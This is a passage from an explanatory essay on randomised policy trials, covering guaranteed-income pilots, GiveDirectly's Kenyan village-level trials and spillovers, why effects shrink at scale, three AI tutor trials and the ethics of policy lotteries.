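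In the four pilots with at least 500 recipients, employment fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points. These estimates are much closer together, ranging from a 5-point fall to a 0.2-point rise, but they also have weaknesses. The Los Angeles pilot, the largest, lost 55% of its sample. *Household Responses to Guaranteed Income* reports that the Compton lottery covered 2,097 households, but the researchers surveyed only 1,074 people.

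Corinth and Mayhew work at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington. AEI takes no official positions, but several of its publications oppose guaranteed income. AEI's *Evaluating Guaranteed Income Projects* calls a universal basic income "extraordinarily expensive", and a recent commentary is titled *UBI Breeds Dependence and Restricts Opportunity* (2026). Corinth and Mayhew are more careful in their review. They warn against using even the best pilots to predict the effects of a permanent national scheme, partly because all of those pilots overlapped with the pandemic or its aftermath.

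Researchers who support guaranteed income read similar evidence differently. In a review published before AEI's, Landry of the Jain Family Institute, which favours the policy, pooled four trials that met strict standards, including three of AEI's four largest. He estimates that about one in a hundred recipients of a typical transfer stops working, and he calls this minimal. He also concedes that the stricter trials did not broadly replicate Stockton's gains in health and full-time work.

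The two reviews' estimates are closer than their reputations suggest. Landry's estimate implies that a 10% increase in income reduces employment by about 1.1%, compared with 1.8% for AEI's four largest pilots. Given the uncertainty, the true effect could easily be the same in both. Whether a reduction of this size is acceptable depends on how much a person values extra income and free time for poor families, which no trial can settle.

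*Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a review of more than 40 pilots, makes the bolder claim that cash strengthens employment. It comes from the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group that helped to pay for the Stockton research. Some of the evidence is from randomised trials, but much of it compares the same people before and after. In Seattle, for example, employment among participants rose from 37% to 66%. Such comparisons are weak evidence because employment can rise for other reasons. In the OpenResearch trial, full-time work rose by more than 14 percentage points over three years, and it rose slightly less among those who received the money.

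### "People did not stop working"

When the final Stockton results came out, Tubbs told CalMatters that "people did not stop working". West and Castro also called the finding of no significant difference in employment particularly important, given fears that unconditional cash would make people unproductive.

Even with many survey responses missing, the Stockton trial would have detected a change as large as half of the recipients quitting their jobs. But the published statistics for the second year imply a confidence interval for the effect on employment that runs from a fall of about 11 percentage points to a rise of about 19. This includes both zero and the 4-point fall that OpenResearch later found, so a government worried about such a fall could not rule it out from a finding of "no significant effect". A report on a small trial should therefore give the confidence interval next to any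 statement about significance.

A larger sample would have narrowed the interval, but a city planning for ordinary times would still have had only the first year to go on. Unlike Finland's activation model, pandemic relief was available to both groups, so the second-year comparison was still fair, but it measured what $500 adds when Congress is already sending people money. With 1,400 people in each group, the researchers could have measured that quite precisely, and the answer would be useful in the next emergency.

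## What Kenya shows about spillovers and duration

In Finland and Stockton, most of a recipient's neighbors got nothing, and every recipient knew the payments would end after two years. A permanent national basic income would differ on both points. GiveDirectly's trial in Kenya comes closer, because it pays every adult in a village and has promised some villages 12 years of payments.

### Why the lottery drew villages

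If the lottery had assigned individual households, spillovers would have distorted the comparison. Recipients would have spent much of their money nearby, so neighbours in the control group who sold eggs would have sold more, and those who hired farmhands might have had to pay them more. A larger sample would have made the estimate more precise without removing the distortion.

Assigning whole villages puts most of these neighbours on the same side of the comparison. It also fits a policy meant for everyone. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, describe a trial in Siaya and Bomet, two of Kenya's poorer rural counties, where 85% of households had gone hungry at least once in the previous year. J-PAL's *The Effects Of A Universal Basic Income In Kenya* puts the size of the trial at 14,474 households in 295 villages, while the researchers' own census found 15,189.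 A lottery divided the villages into four groups, or arms:

- In 44 villages, each adult receives about $22.50 a month for 12 years.
- In 80 villages, each adult received the same monthly sum for two years.
- In 71 villages, each adult received a lump sum of about $500, in two halves two months apart. This was worth roughly as much as two years of monthly payments.
- In 100 villages, the control group, nobody received anything.

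Payments began in the first half of 2018 and went to about 23,000 adults. The researchers surveyed about 30 households in each village beforehand and again around the end of 2019. They gave every adult in those households a mobile phone, which made people easier to find again. The second survey reached 97% of the households. The researchers also interviewed village elders, counted businesses and recorded market prices. Two of them, Michael Faye and Paul Niehaus, are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly, but the team had registered its main outcomes in advance.

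### The price of assigning groups

People in the same village share rain, soil and a market, so their incomes tend to rise and fall together. Interviewing a second household in a village therefore adds less information than interviewing one in another village. Statisticians measure how alike villagers are with the intraclass correlation, written rho, which is the share of an outcome's total variation that lies between villages. Rho ranges from 0, where neighbours are no more alike than people from different villages, to 1, where everyone in a village has the same outcome and one interview per village would be enough.

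The loss of information is known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × rho

Here m is the number of households per village. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of individually assigned households that would provide the same precision. The Kenyan villages have about 49 households each. With an illustrative rho of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 48 × 0.05, or 3.4, so 14,474 households provide the same precision as about 4,300 assigned individually. The minimum detectable effect increases by a factor of √3.4, making it 84% larger than under individual assignment.

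Interviewing more people in each village does little to fix this. With the same rho, 30 interviews in each of the 295 villages give about as much information as 3,600 independent households. Interviewing all 14,474 households would take 64% more interviews and add only 18% more information. Even if the villages were unlimited in size, 295 of them could not give more information than 295 ÷ 0.05, or 5,900, independent households.

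Better precision requires more villages, and each extra village in a payment arm means paying everyone who lives there. Banerjee and colleagues therefore chose small villages, with no more than 100 households in Siaya and 73 in Bomet. Before the trial, they calculated how many villages per arm they would need to detect a 30% change. They needed 13 for outcomes such as working hours, on which neighbours are not much alike, and 55 for consumption.

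### Two years in

By the second survey, all three payment arms had received roughly nine-tenths of the two-year total. The table gives the effects as percentages of the control average. An asterisk means the 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Outcome | 12-year payment | 2-year payment | Lump sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net revenues of businesses and farms | +52%* | +27% | +65%* |
| Number of businesses and farms | +14%* | +5% | +20%* |
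| Hours of wage work | −10%* | −7% | −3% |
| Hours of self-employment outside farming | +18% | +17%* | +16% |
| Wages for farm work | +19%* | +17%* | +9% |
| Wages for construction work | +40%* | +22%* | +31%* |
| Household consumption | +5% | +8%* | +7% |
| Value of farmland, as owners estimate it | +22%* | +19%* | +16%* |
| Score on a depression questionnaire | −12%* | −11%* | −6%* |

People did not work less overall. In the 12-year arm, the confidence interval for the change in a household's total hours runs from about -3% to +7%, which rules out a large reduction. Some people stopped working on other people's farms and started small businesses, mostly shops. Workers from outside the village seem to have filled the jobs they left, and wages rose. The wage figures come from village elders and cover only the roughly 60% of villages where hiring outsiders was common.

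Net revenues are revenues minus costs, but the costs here exclude the family's own labour, so part of the 52% gain is payment for the extra hours people spent in their shops.

The land values are the least certain figures in the table. Only about 2% of households had sold land in the year before a later phone survey, so owners had few sales on which to base their estimates. They owned hardly any more land than before and had improved their buildings only a little. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the villages may have become more attractive places to live, and new households did move into the villages that received lump sums.

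All three payments reduced depression, but the lump sum reduced it only about half as much as the 12-year payment, even though it produced the largest business gains. Lump-sum recipients may have worried because they had already made their investments and had nothing more to fall back on. A simpler possible explanation is that most monthly recipients had been paid in the 40 days before the survey, while no lump-sum recipients had.

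### The same money with a different promise

By the time of the survey, people in the 12-year and 2-year arms had received about the same amount, in the same monthly payments. The main difference was that people in the 12-year arm could expect another decade of payments, while those in the 2-year arm could expect a few more months.

Banerjee and colleagues explain how the length of the payments could affect a decision to open a shop. They assume that a shop needs a large sum to open and then earns a good return on every further dollar of stock. They also assume that nobody can borrow and that savings lose value while people build them up. A household on the 2-year payment must spend less for many months to save the starting sum, and by the time the shop opens, the payments that would buy more stock are about to end. A household on the 12-year payment makes the same sacrifice but can keep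 adding stock for years.

The researchers simulated this choice with a shop that cost $2,900 and a lump sum of $3,000, both in dollars adjusted for Kenya's lower prices. The lump-sum household opened the shop immediately, the 12-year household opened it after saving for a while, and the 2-year household never opened it. When the researchers halved the cost of the shop, all three households opened it immediately. The promise of longer payments therefore matters most when an investment is large compared with the monthly payment.

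Other explanations are possible. People with a guaranteed income may take more risks, and a shopkeeper in a village that gets payments for 12 years can expect customers to have money for years. Recipients could also borrow against future payments, but household debt in the 12-year arm did not rise.

Savings clubs offer some support for the model. Members of these clubs pay into a common pot and take turns receiving all of it, which turns small payments into a large sum. Contributions were 70% above the control average in the 12-year arm and only 8% above it in the 2-year arm. But these figures come from a phone survey in late 2022 that asked about the previous three years. The 2-year payments had stopped by mid-2020, so some of the gap probably arose because only the 12-year group was still receiving money.

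The evidence that the promise itself changed behaviour is weaker than the table suggests. If the 12-year and 2-year payments had the same effect on net revenues, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about one time in three. For the number of businesses, the figure is about one in eight. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that people in the 12-year arm had "very different outcomes", but they caution in an appendix that comparisons between arms are only suggestive because the trial was too small for them. They had predicted the direction of the difference in advance, which strengthens the evidence. The evidence for a difference between the lump sum and the 2-year payment is stronger, with a p-value of 0.01 for the number of businesses.

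A government that pilots a permanent policy for two years should still take seriously the risk that the pilot mismeasures the policy's effects. If the Kenyan estimates are right, a two-year pilot would have shown only about half of the gain in net revenues that the promise of long-term payments produced. There is no simple way to correct for this, because the estimate for consumption was higher in the two-year arm than in the long-term arm.

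In richer countries the main worry is that recipients will work less, and a short pilot could understate that effect. A Stockton recipient who knew the money would soon stop had good reason to keep a job, and might have decided differently with a lifetime guarantee. The Kenyan trial found no clear difference in working hours between the 12-year and 2-year arms, but few people there had a steady job to give up. Twelve years is also not permanent, though the researchers hope it feels that way in the early years. That will become less true as 2030 approaches.

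### What the prices could not rule out

If shops raise prices once their customers have money, some of the extra revenue is only inflation. Banerjee and colleagues recorded prices once during the follow-up, in about 100 markets, and compared markets by the share of nearby study households that had received payments.

The researchers estimated that prices were about 10% higher in a market where all of these households had received money than in one where none had, with an interval from about 10% lower to about 35% higher. The estimate is imprecise because most markets drew customers from several arms, so few came close to either extreme. The researchers correctly say they cannot reject the hypothesis that prices stayed the same, but they also cannot reject a rise large enough to explain most of the 41% increase in revenue in the 12-year villages. For the lump-sum arm alone, the estimated price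 rise was 39%, with an interval that just excludes zero. The researchers made many such estimates, so one of them could easily look significant by chance.

Inflation cannot explain the results for the number of businesses and hours worked, because those counts do not depend on prices. An earlier trial in the same region gives a better reason to doubt that prices rose much.

### Measuring what reaches the neighbours

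*General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial designed to measure spillovers rather than avoid them. Between 2014 and 2017, GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in Siaya. The trial covered 653 villages, and a lottery selected which of them would receive transfers. In the selected villages, the money went to every household with a thatched roof, about a third of the total. In the 12 months when transfers peaked, they amounted to more than 15% of those villages' economic output.

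The researchers randomly assigned groups of neighbouring villages to be high-intensity or low-intensity areas. They then randomly chose which villages would receive money, picking two-thirds of those in high-intensity areas and one-third of those in low-intensity areas. As a result, some villages that received nothing had many recipients nearby and others had few, by chance. If shops did better in the first kind of village than in the second, the money had crossed village boundaries.

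To use this variation fully, Egger and colleagues added up the money that had gone to villages at different distances from each household. They did not know how far the effects would travel, so they chose a statistical rule in advance for setting the distance. For nearly every outcome, the rule gave a radius of two kilometres. The average household had seven other villages within that radius.

About 18 months after payments began, recipients were spending $339 a year more than they would have without the programme. Households that had received nothing were spending $335 more, a rise of 13%. They had not borrowed or sold assets, and recipients had given them very little. Most of their extra income came from wages, as local businesses sold more and paid more for labour. A study that used these neighbours as its control group could have concluded that the $1,000 transfers barely raised household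 spending. The bias would probably have been smaller in a lottery among poor households alone, because most of the gains outside the recipient group went to the better-off.

Assigning cash by whole village would not have been enough to measure its effect here either. Business revenue rose by an estimated 65% in villages that received money and 48% in villages that did not, yet a simple comparison of the two groups shows no gain. Egger and colleagues warn that trials that assign treatment by village and assume no spillovers to other villages may be unsound in densely populated areas.

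This warning applies to the later basic income trial. Banerjee and colleagues tested for effects on nearby villages and mostly found none, but they did not expect to detect any because their study villages were about half as dense and less than half as numerous as those in the earlier trial. If control villages gained from their neighbours' money, the figures in the table are too low. Migration could bias them the other way. Villages that received lump sums ended up with 13% more households than control villages, and if some of the newcomers came from control villages, part of the growth only moved from one village to another.

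### A multiplier of about 2.5

Egger and colleagues also estimated a transfer multiplier, the total increase in local output for each dollar given. They got 2.58 by adding up spending and 2.47 by adding up incomes. Many accounts of cash transfers quote the average, about 2.5, without its margin of error.

The standard error is 1.39, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to a little over 5. If the true multiplier were 1, chance would produce an average this high about one time in seven. The estimate is imprecise partly because the researchers surveyed few households in the first months, when recipients were probably spending fastest. Leaving out the first nine months gives lower estimates of 2.07 and 1.44.

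The price estimate is much more precise. Workers collected prices for 70 products in all 61 of the area's markets every month for at least two years. Average inflation due to the payments was 0.1%, with an upper limit of 0.22%. Even in the month when a market received the most money, the average effect was 0.4%, with an upper limit of 1%. The method would miss a price rise that spread evenly across the whole area, but a large one seems unlikely.

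Idle capacity may explain how spending could rise so much with so little inflation. The average business outside farming had about two customers an hour. A miller who spends most of the day waiting can grind twice as much grain without buying a second mill. Prices might rise more in an economy with less idle capacity, and taxpayers rather than foreign donors would have to fund a national scheme. Economists therefore need models of the whole economy to predict the effects of such a scheme.

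GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, adjusts the spillover results downwards in *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024), partly because the wider evidence is less favourable.

### Later follow-ups

The longest follow-up so far concerns the earlier trial. *Long-Run Enterprise Responses to Redistribution* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2023) gives preliminary estimates from five to seven years after the payments. Revenue from non-farm businesses was still 25% higher where more money had arrived, though the confidence interval included zero. Village population was 23% higher, a statistically significant difference. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) reports that recipients were still spending about 12% more than similar households up to seven years later. The charity has an obvious interest in this result, and the researchers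 have not yet published it. They expect to release ten-year results within a year.

Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, collected records of more than 100,000 births in the 653 villages. Allowing for spillovers, they estimate that the cash reduced deaths before age one by 48% and before age five by 45%. A study that ended after two years and measured only work and spending would have missed these reductions.

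The basic income researchers also ran phone surveys in 2020, during the pandemic. J-PAL reports less hunger and better mental health among recipients, with the most durable effects in the 12-year arm. The 2-year payments had ended by then, so the arms differed in whether people were still being paid as well as in what they expected.

### Choosing the unit and the promise

Before choosing a unit of assignment, researchers should ask how an effect could spread and how far. If a programme changes little outside the recipient's home, they can assign individuals and keep the precision. If it works through local shops and wages, they need units that contain most of the trading. But very large units soon become impractical. The 295 Kenyan villages belong to about 21 larger administrative areas. If the lottery had drawn whole areas, and rho were still 0.05, the 14,474 households would have provided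 only as much information as about 410 independent households. Two-stage lotteries like the one in Siaya are often a better choice, because they keep the village as the basic unit and still measure effects that cross village borders. They work only if the effect doesn't reach some places, or is much weaker there.

When people's response depends on how long a policy will last, researchers can also vary the promised duration. They do not have to wait for the longest promise to run out, because people start to act on it immediately. In Kenya, researchers could compare long-term and short-term payments two years into a 12-year commitment. But an honest promise requires someone to fund the full commitment. At $22.50 a month, the payments promised to the 44 long-term villages come to roughly $16 million, more than three times the cost of payments to the 80 short-term villages.

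Finland could have tested duration on a smaller scale by promising 1,000 of its 2,000 recipients five years of payments instead of two. Comparing employment between the two halves in 2017 would have detected any difference of about 6 percentage points or more, but probably not a smaller one. The three extra years would have cost about €20 million, before subtracting the benefits that the payments replaced.

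## Why effects change at scale

Suppose researchers had estimated that the invented town's payments raised employment by 6 percentage points, but when the government extended them to the whole country, the gain was only 1 point. The country's unemployed may differ from the town's. A national agency may run the scheme less well than the council did. Wages and prices may change once everyone receives the money, and taxes have to fund the payments. People may also treat a permanent payment differently from a temporary one. These losses can't just be added together, because if the agency fails to send the money, the other factors make no difference. The 6-point estimate for the town may also have been wrong.

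### Effects that were too large to begin with

The best evidence on this last possibility concerns nudges, which are small changes in how officials present a choice, such as a reminder letter or a simpler form. For *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained the results of every trial run by two American "nudge units", teams that test such changes for government agencies. They analysed 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people and compared them with trials from academic journals. On average, nudges raised take-up of a service or behaviour by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the government trials.

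According to DellaVigna and Linos's 2020 draft, the median academic nudge reached 484 people and had a minimum detectable effect of 6.3 points, compared with 10,006 people and 0.8 points in the government units. The academic figure implies a standard error of about 2.25 points, so an estimate has to exceed 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 1.4 points, a trial of that size will find a significant gain only about one time in eleven, and the estimate will then be at least three times the true effect.

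This does little harm if researchers publish everything. But the draft estimates that an academic trial with no significant result had about a one in ten chance of being published, though this figure is uncertain. The nudge units had recorded all their trials, so the failures counted too. In the published article, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap, or about 5 of the 7.3 points, to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges. For example, academics more often dealt with people in person, while agencies sent letters and emails.

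DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict the average effect in the government trials. The median forecast was 4 points, while nudge practitioners predicted 1.95. A government that reads about a small, successful pilot should therefore lower its estimate of the effect before considering what will change at scale.

### Different people

If researchers know how an effect varies between groups, they can adjust the average effect for a different population. Suppose the payments raise employment by 9 percentage points among people who have been out of work for less than a year, and by 3 points among everyone else. In a town with equal numbers of each, the average effect is 6 points. In a country where only a fifth have been out of work for less than a year, it is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 3, or 4.2 points.

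In *Randomization in the tropics revisited*, Deaton (2019) recommends planning for this by sampling the relevant groups separately. Reweighting requires a trial that includes every group that matters. Finland left out employed people, so reweighting its results could not show what they would do. Reweighting also assumes that long-term unemployed people in the town respond like those elsewhere, which may be wrong if the town has more jobs.

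### The same contract from another employer

*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that changed both the people receiving a programme and the organisation delivering it. The programme gave schools contract teachers, who earn much less than civil servants and lack their job security. Such teachers had raised pupils' test scores in earlier trials in western Kenya and India. In June 2010 the researchers extended the idea to 24 government primary schools in each of Kenya's eight provinces. They randomly assigned 64 schools to get a teacher through the charity World Vision, 64 to get one through the Ministry of Education, and 64 to get none. The contracts, dates and tests were the same for both employers.

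By October 2011, pupils in the charity's schools scored 0.18 standard deviations above the control group. The earlier trial in western Kenya had found a gain of about 0.3, so the programme had a smaller effect in other provinces but still worked. In the ministry's schools, the gain was 0.02.

The paper describes the ministry's result as "zero impact", which is a little too strong. The confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.20, so it includes the charity's estimate. The gap between the two employers also depends on adjusting for pre-trial test scores. Without the adjustment, the charity's schools finished 0.15 above the control group and the ministry's 0.12. The ministry's schools happened to start ahead, and the unadjusted comparison counts that lead as part of the ministry's effect. Bold and colleagues checked the lottery and the tests for errors and found nothing serious, so the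 adjustment seems right, but a gap in the unadjusted scores would have been more convincing.

Part of the explanation is ordinary administration. The ministry's schools had a teacher in post for an average of 11.6 months out of 17, compared with 13.0 for the charity's schools. The ministry also paid salaries later and made fewer monitoring visits.

Bold and colleagues suspect that the contracts also became less effective at motivating teachers. Contract teachers have a reason to work hard if they could lose their jobs for performing poorly. In October 2010, before the pilot had finished, the ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them, and the government granted these in September 2011. Teachers working for the ministry in the trial could reasonably hope for permanent jobs too. The researchers found signs of this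 effect only in the ministry's schools, and they call this evidence tentative.

If this explanation is right, the programme failed partly because it had grown, since a union has little reason to oppose a charity that employs a few dozen teachers.

The trial also tested different versions of the contract. Scores rose most, by 0.4 standard deviations, where teachers got the higher of two salaries and parents' committees were trained to supervise them. Only 16 schools had both, so the figure is rough. The government did not adopt that combination nationally.

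### Taxes, wages and the next generation

A trial can vary who delivers a program, but it cannot give half of a national economy a basic income and compare it with the other half. Economists therefore use models to estimate economy-wide effects. In *Universal Basic Income: A Dynamic Assessment*, Daruich and Fernández (2024) simulated paying every American adult about $1,000 a month, funded by higher taxes on wages.

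The people in the model grow up, may go to college, work, have children and retire. They decide how much to work and save, how much to invest in their children's skills, and how much money to pass on. Their wages are unpredictable, and they cannot fully insure against this or borrow freely. In the model, a basic income therefore protects people in bad years and helps them pay for college. In their 2022 manuscript, Daruich and Fernández matched the model to American data from around 2000. They then checked that its people responded to extra money roughly as lottery winners and families receiving cash did in other studies.

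The tax leads people to work less. Parents also invest less in their children's skills because those skills will earn less after tax, and fewer children go to college. Savings fall too, so the country has less capital and collects less tax on it, and the tax on wages has to rise further. In the manuscript, national output eventually falls by almost 20%, and the loss of capital accounts for half of this. People who are adults at the time of the reform lose the equivalent of 6% of their consumption. In the long run the loss is 22%, although inequality is lower.

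When the researchers then held children's skills fixed in the model, the long-run loss halved. When they held the capital stock and the interest rate fixed, adults at the time of the reform gained. A two-year cash trial misses both mechanisms, because the recipients' children are still growing up and a few thousand people do not change a country's savings.

In this model, wages and interest rates adjust in ways that reduce the losses, so a small trial leaves out this benefit as well as the taxes.

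How a government funds the payments can determine whether they produce gains or losses. In Daruich and Fernández's model, every generation gained on average when a tax on consumption funded the payments. But they show that the gain came from replacing taxes on wages with taxes on consumption, and would have been larger without the basic income. They also discuss models by Conesa and colleagues and by Luduvice, which find long-run gains from payments of a similar size. Both models use consumption taxes, and neither includes parents' investment in their children.

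The 22% estimate depends on whether parents cut back on their children's education when taxes rise, as the model assumes. The model also leaves out mental health, where the Finnish evidence suggests a benefit. Daruich and Fernández still found significant losses when they made people in the model less responsive to wages and less concerned about their children. But the rival models show that results depend heavily on what economists choose to include, so this kind of modeling is more useful for identifying what a trial misses than for predicting the size of the effects.

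These reactions matter less for smaller policies. Landry cites an official estimate that the economy's reaction to an expanded American child tax credit, costing about $100 billion a year, would add less than 10% to the direct cost. A full basic income is far larger. Brookings' *Scaling up social policies* describes a German pilot that paid 122 people €1,200 a month for three years and cost €5.2 million. Paying every adult German the same monthly amount would cost almost €1 trillion a year.

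Permanent payments may also have different effects from temporary ones. In Kenya, as the last section described, people with 12 years of payments ahead of them may have invested more than those with two. Landry quotes a review of research on family income and children, which found that the studies showing benefits all involved income that parents could expect to last for years. Many of the studies that found little effect involved temporary income or unexpected lump sums. A permanent basic income might therefore help children more than any pilot suggests, but the taxes that fund it might hurt them in the way Daruich and Fernández describe. A short trial funded by donations cannot show which effect is larger.

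### When a result travels

Deaton and Cartwright argue that we can apply a trial result elsewhere only if we know its support factors, the other conditions the effect depended on. For contract teachers, one support factor may have been the belief that they could lose their jobs for bad work. Researchers running a charity's programme could easily overlook this belief because teachers in such a programme always held it.

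Deaton argues that external validity depends on where people use a result and is not a property of the study itself, so the same trial can be a good guide in one country and a bad one in another. One type of anti-poverty programme worked in several countries, but he doubts that government workers, who have their own financial and political incentives, could repeat that success.

Experimenters reply that they can test such conditions. Bold and colleagues make this case, having used a randomised trial to find out why a programme might fail at scale, which critics say trials do badly. The nudge units ran their trials inside government agencies on ordinary members of the public, so their 1.4 points needed much less extrapolation. Deaton similarly suggests that if a training scheme would produce so many trained workers that their wages fell, researchers could include a low-wage arm in the trial.

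The reply is convincing for differences in people and deliverers, which researchers can vary by lottery, but much weaker for taxes and permanence. Researchers also have to think of a condition before they can test it, which requires the kind of theory Deaton and Cartwright call for.

### Testing the version that can be built

Most trials compare a control group (A) with the best available version of a programme (B), which often has unusually good staff and close supervision. John List, an economist at the University of Chicago, proposes adding a third arm (C) for the version that would be feasible at scale. The Center for Global Development's *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026) calls this "Option C thinking" and recommends it for trials of AI.

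The ministry's arm in Kenya was effectively an option C. If Bold and colleagues had tested only the charity's version, they would have reported a success in all eight provinces.

The extra arm is expensive because comparing two versions of a programme takes a large sample. The standard error that Bold and colleagues report implies that the smallest gap their trial would probably have detected between the charity's effect and the ministry's was about 0.27 standard deviations. The charity's whole effect was 0.18. Detecting a gap of that size reliably would have taken about 140 schools in each arm, more than twice as many as the trial had.

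A government short of money could drop B and compare C with the control group, since C is the version it would introduce. But if C then failed, nobody would know whether the idea or the delivery was at fault. Bold and colleagues could blame the delivery because the charity's arm succeeded. Even with all three arms, the ministry might have tried harder in 64 schools that researchers were watching than it would in 20,000.

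### Three AI tutors

AI programmes vary from place to place in the same way. An AI tutor is a chatbot that explains problems and asks a student questions, usually without simply giving the answers. Three randomised trials of such tutors, all reported in 2026, had conflicting results.

Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone, where a lottery decided which mathematics classes would use Google's tutor. After eight weeks, pupils in the chosen classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on tests than pupils in the other classes.

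*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two years. In randomly chosen grades, pupils who were behind in mathematics practised on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo available. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year.

In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran a trial with 2,379 undergraduates at a large American public university. In sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

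| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | US university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Ordinary classes, grades 7 and 8 | Struggling pupils, grades 6 to 8 | Undergraduates in several disciplines |
| Use of the tutor | In pairs, in lessons planned by the teacher | One click away during practice sessions | Access as part of the course |
| Comparison | Usual lessons | Usual remedial sessions, some with other software | Usual course without the tutor |
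| Outcome | Test written by an outside firm | District's benchmark test | Final grade |
| Effect (standard deviations) | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 |

The first two results may not conflict, because the confidence interval for Sierra Leone (0.03 to 0.49) includes the Tennessee estimate. The university result differs more, but it is less certain than it looks from the headline figure. Across all courses, the loss was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not quite statistically significant at the usual threshold.

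How students used the tutors probably explains much of the difference in results. Teachers in Sierra Leone introduced each topic, had pupils work with the tutor in pairs, and then led a discussion. Their classes averaged about 15 hours of use. In Tennessee, the median pupil sent Khanmigo a message on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts. The Tennessee trial was therefore mainly a test of extra practice. Oreopoulos and Low note that the gains resemble those from Khan Academy without an AI tutor, but that comparison relies on separate, non-randomised research. A third group using Khan Academy with Khanmigo switched off would have shown directly how much the tutor added.

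At the university, participation in the online course system fell by 0.90 standard deviations. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor reduced students' engagement with existing learning activities. Pupils in the other two trials used their tutors in supervised sessions, where they had fewer chances to skip other work.

The students also differed. In Sierra Leone the tutor helped stronger pupils more, with the gain rising by about 0.2 for each standard deviation in starting score. A pupil one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06. All the Tennessee pupils were in remedial sessions, so a small effect there roughly fits this pattern, although nobody knows whether the pattern holds in another country with another tutor.

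The comparison groups may matter as much. Sierra Leone is short of qualified teachers, while Tennessee's control group already had small-group teaching and many of its pupils used other mathematics software. The Center for Global Development warns that people in control groups increasingly adopt AI on their own, and students at an American university can easily open a general chatbot. Grades also measure different things than tests do. If an instructor gives marks for participation, a student who takes part less can get a lower grade without having learned less.

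A fourth trial makes it hard to blame the university setting alone. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.59. Instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes, and the researchers measured learning mostly with supervised paper exams. In Sierra Leone, teachers had also shaped how pupils used the tutor. Teacher involvement may therefore be a support factor, but none of these trials assigned it at random. The difference between using exams and using grades to measure learning could also explain part of the contrast between the two university results.

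Google's team, testing its own company's product, plans further trials in other countries. These will show how much the effect varies, but the researchers can explain the variation only if they also change one condition at a time. For example, they could have some teachers build lessons around the tutor and others merely make it available. In Sierra Leone the classes had one of Google's stronger models, a day of training for each teacher and a device for every two pupils. An option C arm could instead use a cheaper model that runs on ordinary phones, with training from the ministry's own staff.

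## Consent, risk and ending a trial

The trials described so far used a lottery to decide who got money, a teacher or a tutor and who went without. Researchers use lotteries to learn, but a government that runs a trial also has duties to the people in both groups.

### For and against a lottery

Governments have a duty to secure certain outcomes for their residents, such as safety, basic health care and enough to eat, but they often do not know which policies will achieve them. Trials are among the best ways to find out, so a government may run them, and sometimes ought to. Douglas MacKay, who works on the ethics of public policy at the University of North Carolina, gives an example in *Government Policy Experiments and the Ethics of Randomization* (2020). Housing agencies in and around Seattle offered randomly chosen families with housing vouchers help with finding a home. Of the families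 who got help, 54% moved to neighbourhoods with better prospects for their children, compared with 14% of the others.

Opponents of random assignment appeal to the same duties. They argue that if a government owes everyone the same minimum, it may not give some people less in order to learn something. They also object that a lottery ignores people's needs, and that when officials expect one group to do better, they are knowingly giving the other less than they owe it.

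Useful knowledge does not justify every way of getting it, and people in the control group have a complaint only if the government owed them what the treatment group received.

Many people also dislike trials in which nobody knows which policy is better. MacKay cites a study in which people judged a randomised comparison of two policies less appropriate than imposing either one on everyone. He responds with an example in which experts expect two policies to score 6 each, but one will in fact score 8. If the government imposes the other policy on everyone, some people are worse off than they would be in a trial, nobody is better off, and the government never discovers its mistake.

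### Policy equipoise

In medicine, equipoise means honest disagreement among experts about which treatment is better. Doctors owe their patients the best available treatment, so they may leave the choice to chance only when the profession does not know which treatment that is. Social scientists have no such duty to the people they study. MacKay (2018), in *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs*, therefore bases a similar rule on the duties of the government that runs, funds or authorises the trial:

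1. A government owes its residents the best proven policy that respects their rights and that it could afford if it raised and spent money justly.
2. A trial puts some residents on a different policy.
3. The government may therefore run the trial only if experts know that the different policy is better, or reasonably disagree about whether it is.

MacKay calls this rule policy equipoise. The standard for each arm of a trial is the best feasible policy, which may be much better than what people actually get. He imagines an American state that could afford to extend public health insurance but refuses to. The state randomly assigns uninsured people to a bare-bones insurance plan or to nothing. The trial leaves nobody worse off, but it is still wrong because people in both arms get less than the state owes them.

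The equipoise rule is hard to apply to cash trials, since few experts doubt that a poor person is better off with more money. A trial in Ontario, Canada, offered single people up to C$16,989 a year, less half of their earnings, while the ordinary benefit was at most C$8,472, so there was no equipoise between the two on income alone.

MacKay argues that the trial was still acceptable because Ontario did not yet owe anyone the larger payment. The province did not know whether it could afford the payment for everyone, partly because it did not know how many people would work less or how much it would save on health care. If the ordinary benefit was the best feasible policy, the control group received what the province owed them and the treatment group received more. In his 2020 paper, MacKay treats equipoise as one of several grounds that can justify a lottery, no longer as a requirement.

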